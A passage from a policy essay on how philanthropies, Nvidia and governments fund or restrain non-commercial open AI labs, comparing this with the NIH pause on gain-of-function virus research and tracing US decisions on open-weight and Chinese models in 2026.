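| Chip or cloud company | Nvidia | $77 million to the same Ai2 project |
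| Chip or cloud company | Google | Chips for Marin's early models |
| Foundation | Fund for Science and Technology | Main support for Ai2 |
| Foundation | Omidyar Network | Grants to EleutherAI |
| Private donors | Jensen and Lori Huang's foundation | Chips for Marin's largest run |

Most of these contributions are small by industry standards. The Huangs' gift to Marin, for instance, would cost about $4 million to rent at the prices used earlier. EleutherAI runs on less than $3 million a year, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). Its other backers have included Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) and the companies Hugging Face and Stability AI.

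Some donors could give far more. In 2018 the financier Stephen Schwarzman gave MIT $350 million for a college of computing, which is about the price of two training runs of 10^26 operations. But a donor might understandably prefer to fund a college, which lasts for decades, over a model that is out of date within a year or two.

Philanthropies have mostly stopped trying to match companies. Schmidt Sciences, funded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, has paid for AI tools to study paintings with the Louvre. Ai2 builds software that detects illegal fishing, and its main backer has reportedly turned towards such practical uses. Mike Kubzansky, who runs the Omidyar Network, told The Chronicle that donors "can't play on the capital expenditure turf" but can pay for safeguards that companies neglect.

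Investors offer outside labs more money if they become commercial. Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI, told The Chronicle that a prominent venture capitalist had promised to raise $100 million for the lab if it gave up its non-profit status. She declined. That sum would have bought about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, nine times the compute of the original Apertus run.

### Why large projects depend on so few people

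A project that costs $160 million and earns nothing has perhaps a handful of possible backers. If each of n funders turns it down with probability q, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse is

qⁿ

If q is 80%, the project fails 41% of the time with four possible funders and about once in 70,000 times with fifty. Real funders also talk to each other and worry about the same risks, so they tend to refuse the same projects, and four of them could easily agree on a common policy.

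A small project may not need a funder. The GPT-2 run that helped establish Muon cost $175, and the final training of s1 cost about $16. Withholding a grant would not stop work like that, so a government that wanted to stop it would have to regulate what people do with ordinary computers.

Funders can also shape a field without meaning to. *Position* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes how European public programmes gave computing time to many separate language models, including CroissantLLM for French, Minerva for Italian and Poro for Finnish. Each model served its language, but the grants split a limited supply of computing so finely that no project had enough for a frontier model. European projects have since moved towards joint multilingual models, such as EuroLLM. Splitting the supply probably had more effect than any conditions the funders attached to the grants.

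### Nvidia without Jensen Huang

Nvidia supports both outsiders and commercial developers. It has pledged at least $107 million to non-commercial work, counting the Ai2 project and its contribution to the American research-computing pilot. It also trains its own open-weight Nemotron models and invests in companies that do the same. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) puts its investment in the start-up Reflection AI at about $800 million. Reflection released its first model, Beam, in October 2026. In November Reflection was only level with the university-built K2 Horizon, so the large investment has not yet put it ahead of the best-funded outsiders.

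On 12 November 2026, Nvidia announced that Jensen Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and board member with immediate effect. *Jensen Huang, an architect of the AI boom, resigns as Nvidia CEO* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios, noted that the company gave no reason. Press coverage linked the resignation to Huang's private life, not to open models. Colette Kress, the finance chief, took over temporarily.

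Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, calls this a major setback for American open models. He accepts that Nvidia still has a financial reason to support them, because they create many smaller customers. If a few large labs bought most of its chips, they could design their own and cut into its profits. But funding open models increases chip sales only indirectly and slowly. Lambert thinks Huang was willing to make that bet, as founders often are, and that his successors will concentrate on keeping customers supplied. He expects the funding to shrink. He also credits Huang with using his political influence to protect open models from hasty regulation, which an interim chief executive may be less able to do.

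The argument is plausible for new funding but weaker for existing commitments. Nvidia's board says it expects customer commitments and product plans to continue, and the first computers for the Ai2 project were already running in May. Huang's foundation doesn't depend on his job. Three weeks of evidence is too little to judge the argument, but it is uncomfortable for outsiders that one man's departure could change their prospects this much.

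Lambert also quotes Dylan Patel, the chief executive of SemiAnalysis, who doubts that a few billion dollars would be enough to beat Kimi or DeepSeek. Patel thinks talent is the scarce input, since most of the best researchers work at a few closed labs, and he notes that Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta have at times fallen behind Chinese labs while spending more. This is discouraging for funders, because a government can buy chips more easily than it can keep researchers. Staff at EleutherAI have tripled or quadrupled their pay by moving to companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

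### Conditions, access and review

Funders have three main ways to influence what outsiders do with the money. The first is to write conditions into a grant, such as requiring recipients to publish the training data, test for dangerous skills or protect the weights from theft. The European Commission, for example, expected winners of its 2024 computing contest either to release their models for non-commercial use or to publish their findings. Such conditions bind only people who want the money, and the funder has to check that recipients comply.

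The operators of public supercomputers have more control over projects. They supply the hardware throughout a project, so they can see how many chips it is using and stop a job while it is running. A team that loses access to a public supercomputer can rent chips instead, but for a large run it needs one of the few backers who can afford the rental.

Review before publication matters most for model weights, because a developer can't take them back once they are released. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls on open-weight models therefore work only at the right chokepoints. In the United States, a general licensing system would also raise free-speech questions. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends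 building free-speech protections into such a system anyway. A funder avoids part of this problem because the developer agrees to the review in advance, although American courts limit the conditions a government can attach to its grants.

The other difficulty is that a review may come after the work is done. In 2011 two groups funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass between ferrets through the air. By the time a federal advisory board met, both groups had finished their experiments and Fouchier had described his at a conference. The board asked the journals to leave out important details, then reversed itself in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, and both papers appeared in full. An AI developer who has just spent $16 million on a model will also press hard to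 release it, so it makes sense for a funder and developer to agree before training starts on the tests and what happens if the model fails them.

### The pause on virus research

The argument over the flu experiments led to the best-known American attempt to restrain research by withholding money. In 2014 officials grew more worried about accidents after a series of lapses at federal laboratories, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to anthrax. On 17 October the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible among mammals through the air. It asked scientists with private or existing federal funding to pause voluntarily.

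Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, later said the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had exempted ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS. Some of the MERS work aimed to adapt the virus to mice so that laboratories could test treatments. A rule about dangerous results can thus easily cover protective research too.

The pause did not bind anyone who worked without federal money, and it did not cover other pathogens. Nobody kept a register of privately funded experiments, so nobody knows how many continued. In 2016 the same federal advisory board recommended that the government look for ways to oversee such research regardless of who funded it.

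Even federally funded work was hard to classify. In 2016 NIH officials asked EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit, whether the pause covered its project on bat coronaviruses with a laboratory in Wuhan. They accepted that it did not, provided that the researchers would stop work and report it if an altered virus grew much better than the original. NIH later said EcoHealth had failed to report promptly when this appeared to happen, and in 2023 a federal inspector general found that NIH had not monitored the grant effectively.

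The government lifted the pause in December 2017, after more than three years, and replaced it with a special review of proposals to create or use enhanced pathogens that might cause a pandemic. By early 2019 the reviewers had cleared work by both Kawaoka and Fouchier. The review still didn't cover research with other funding. In 2022 researchers at Boston University made a hybrid of two coronavirus variants without a federal review, and the university said it had not needed one because NIH had not directly paid for the experiments. City officials and the university's safety committee had approved the work. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause and told officials to develop a strategy that also addressed research without federal funding.

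The pause delayed roughly a dozen projects and led to a permanent review. It is hard to say whether the pause made anyone safer, because nobody can observe the accidents that would have happened without it.

A more basic problem with using the NIH pause as a model for AI is that governments fund very little frontier AI. NIH was the main funder of American virology, so its pause affected much of the relevant work. A pause on publicly funded AI training in 2025 would have affected at most 8 of that year's 95 notable models, even if every joint project had depended on public money. It could have stopped a model like Apertus, but companies could still have built far more capable ones.

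### The case for public money

Tan and colleagues give the fullest argument for supporting outsiders. They point out that a volunteer who downloads a large model's weights still needs chips to run it, people to adapt it and user feedback to improve it. They therefore want governments to pay for running and post-training models as well as pre-training them, much as governments pay for libraries and roads, and they want public institutions to maintain the resulting models. Several of these researchers work for organisations that promote public AI, but their account of the costs agrees with the evidence on what outsiders can afford.

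Supporters also argue that outsiders make scrutiny possible. Researchers who can see only a model's outputs can't check whether its training data contained the test questions, or trace unwanted behavior to its source. A company can withdraw any access it gives outside auditors, and auditors often can't confirm that they tested the version customers use. A fully open model such as Olmo avoids these problems.

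Many supporters of outside AI research worry most about concentrated power. *The AI frontier is closing* (Heath, 2026) describes a San Francisco meeting convened by Andy Konwinski's Laude Institute, where Konwinski told researchers that open AI research matters to democracy and that control of the technology was moving behind closed doors. In September, the Open Source Initiative backed calls for more American open models in *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026), arguing that they increase competition through local control and lower costs. Lambert's ATOM Project adds the national argument that American researchers who build on Chinese models depend on decisions made in Beijing and Hangzhou.

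Mozilla gives examples of needs that companies have little reason to meet, including speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that supplied them. Its survey of 1,411 developers also suggests that funders could help a lot by improving tools for open models. Developers get open models into production less often than closed ones, by 12 percentage points, and Mozilla blames poor tools more than weak models. A funder could improve those tools with $5 million, which wouldn't cover one training run of Apertus's size.

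These arguments justify different levels of spending. For scrutiny, a model a year or two behind the frontier is often good enough, as long as it is fully open. Reducing the power of the leading companies would take a model close to their best, and developing one, including experiments, costs hundreds of times as much as Olmo 3's final run.

### Limits for everyone

Other people think a developer's legal form should make no difference, because someone who wants to break into a hospital's network can use a non-profit's model as easily as a company's. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee write in the foreword to a November report that removing the safeguards from a strong open-weight model costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

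Tan and colleagues concede part of this. They write that open models are often less safe than closed ones because many are research projects that nobody prepared for public use, and because volunteers can't reliably pay for years of safety testing. They see this as a reason for more public funding, but someone who favours limits could take it as a reason not to release the models.

Exempting outsiders would also create a loophole. A company could pay a friendly non-profit to do a training run that the rules bar the company from doing. A lab can also change its legal form, as OpenAI did in 2019, and keep the staff and methods it built as a charity.

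The strictest proposals would rule out models that outsiders have already built. In November 2025 researchers at MIRI drafted an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor smaller ones. Training Apertus took nearly seven times that much compute. The researchers believe that AI more capable than people could cause human extinction. If they are right, preventing that matters far more than keeping some university models.

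For now the best reply is that outsiders add little danger of their own. Their models are less capable than the open-weight models that companies already publish, so anyone looking for a dangerous model would download one of those instead. But this reply depends on outsiders staying behind. It would be much weaker if a government gave them ten times as much computing power, as some supporters want, or if the leading open-weight companies stopped publishing their models.

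### Preparing for capabilities to spread

A third group expects dangerous capabilities to spread whatever funders do. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue that large developers tend to find a new capability first and everyone else gets it later. Pilz and colleagues want those developers to test for dangerous capabilities and share what they learn, so that governments can use the delay to build defences or, for the most dangerous capabilities, to slow the spread.

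Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan reach a similar priority with a different argument. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that the speed of the effects will depend on changes in people and organisations. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

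This approach suits funders because a foundation that can't afford a frontier model can still pay to repair widely used software or help hospitals install updates. It also works whether the threat comes from a company, a non-profit or a foreign state. But some defences take longer to put in place than the warning allows. A software maker can fix a flaw in weeks, but many organisations take months to install the fix. Developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes far longer than the six or seven months by which open-weight models trail in cybersecurity.

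### Facts and values in dispute

All three groups accept that capabilities spread, but they disagree about how fast and about what a short delay implies. The House chairmen cite a September finding that an open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release. Someone who wants limits concludes from the five-month gap that governments must act before anyone trains such a model, while someone who puts resilience first may conclude that governments can't act in time and should spend the five months on defence.

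They also disagree about whether outsiders speed up the frontier. By a rough calculation, the direct effect appears small. Frontier effective compute grows about 12-fold a year, with better methods multiplying it by three and larger training runs by four. Suppose academics supply 19% of the progress in methods, as in Barnett's count. Without them, the yearly gain from methods would be 3^0.81, or about 2.4-fold, and effective compute would grow about 9.7-fold. The frontier would need about 13 months to make the progress it now makes in 12. Weighting each idea by the compute it saves would make the estimated delay even shorter.

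That leaves out the people outsiders train. Universities train most of the researchers whom companies hire, and outside labs give some of them their first experience of building a large model. Microsoft, for example, has recruited from Ai2. Tan and colleagues complain that companies also use outsiders' datasets, tests and tools while keeping their own work closed. If they are right, public money for open AI partly subsidises the companies it is meant to balance. I don't know of any good estimate of that subsidy.

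People who agree on these facts may still disagree about whether funders should support or restrain outsiders. They may differ on whether to fear a few companies or governments with unchecked power more than a larger number of criminals with capable software. People also differ on whether scientists should have to justify research before doing it, and on how much risk to accept for work on languages and diseases that companies ignore.

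### Washington's decision on open weights

The American government had to choose between these positions in 2026, mostly because of Chinese companies. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models in July, officials looked for ways to discourage its use. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) lists cybersecurity warnings, limits on government purchasing, and the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply. The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese labs to that list in 2025.

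American companies quickly objected in an open letter on 24 July, urging the government to build a strong American open ecosystem instead of prematurely restricting open-weight models (Chow 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). Nvidia was acting on principle but also protecting its own market.

The White House then exempted American open-weight models from its new review of advanced AI, according to an August report (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The review covers closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber skills, which companies submit voluntarily before release (Xinhua, 2026, *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*). Officials could include open models later if their abilities increase sharply. On safety grounds the exemption is backwards, because a company can still correct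 a closed model after release. It makes more sense if officials judged that American open models were too weak to be a concern and did not want to burden useful technology with a review.

Congress concentrated on government purchasing. A bill introduced in October would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them, and restrictions in the Senate's draft defence budget would cover models fine-tuned or distilled from Chinese ones. Neither measure was law when Zhou described them. If the Senate's version passed, an American university that adapted Alibaba's Qwen, the base model for s1, might be unable to supply the result to the Defense Department.

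In November the administration was considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Two days after that news, the House chairmen published their report. Its 12 recommendations include a national open-weight programme and a ban on Chinese models in federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

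The chairmen also warn that the threat has already arrived, citing public reports that whoever broke into several South Korean financial institutions in September and October used an attack tool running on a DeepSeek model. Lambert had written six days earlier that no popular Chinese open-weight model had yet driven a major hack, though he thought one eventually would. He and the chairmen may simply disagree about how much the DeepSeek model contributed. Lambert expects a well-publicised attack to revive demands for restrictions, perhaps in state legislatures first.

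By early December the government had not banned open-weight models, Chinese or American. Support for American models was growing, but little of it was for outsiders. The chairmen asked the administration to open federal computers to American companies that develop open-weight models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Universities would then have to compete with those companies for computing time unless the government also bought more machines.
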